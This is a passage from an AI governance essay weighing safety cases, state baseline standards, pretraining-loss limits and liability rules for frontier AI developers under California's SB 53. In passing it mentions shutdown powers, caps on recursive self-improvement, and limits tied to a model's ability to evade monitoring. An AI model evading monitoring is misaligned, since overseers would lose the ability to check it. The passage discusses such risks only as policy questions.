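A better commitment would name the tests, require them on the exact version that staff will use, limit access to a list of testers until a named executive signs the results, and specify which results would bar staff from using the model. An inspector could check nearly all of that in a few days. But a company that made such a commitment would expose itself to penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which a competitor with a vaguer commitment would avoid.

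### Who should write the standard

One answer is for the state, instead of the companies, to set baseline standards, as a November 2026 report to Governor Newsom recommends (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The report also recommends mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development and state power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. These are only recommendations, but a baseline would remove the penalty for writing an exact plan, since every company would have to meet the same standards.

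The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The 10^26 threshold supports this argument, since it seems to have gone out of date in about a year. But a rule requiring companies to test a model before staff use it would go out of date much more slowly than a numerical threshold.

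*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using safety cases for AI. Putting the burden of proof on the company would suit a technology with few settled standards, but somebody would have to judge the company's argument, as in Britain. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Thomas Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say that a promise to write a viable safety case is easier to game than a numerical limit.

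They were assessing a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree not to push pretraining loss below a set level until they can understand and monitor their models better. They supported it, but thought other ways of slowing development would work better, partly because companies could game this limit too. For example, a model that never used the letter "Z" would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. Kaplan worries that limiting pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own safety risks. Anthropic instead proposes limits based on a combination of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and its role in developing new systems, with independent evaluators inside the companies.

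A binding number is easy to enforce, but the regulator may end up enforcing the wrong thing, as OSHA did with injury rates.

The Mercatus Center argues that lawsuits and insurance deter refineries more than OSHA does, and the same could be true for AI developers. SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm their models cause downstream, though, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Liability also works best when the company can pay. SB 53 counts property damage as catastrophic above $1 billion, which is two years' revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. The biggest developers could pay for an accident of that size, as BP did, but probably not for a much larger one.

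*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that a powerful regulator could use safety reporting to spy on companies' capabilities, demand backdoors, or retaliate against developers that fall out of political favor. Refinery inspectors seldom see anything as valuable to a government as an unreleased model, so an inspection law for AI would need to specify who may see the records and how they may use them.
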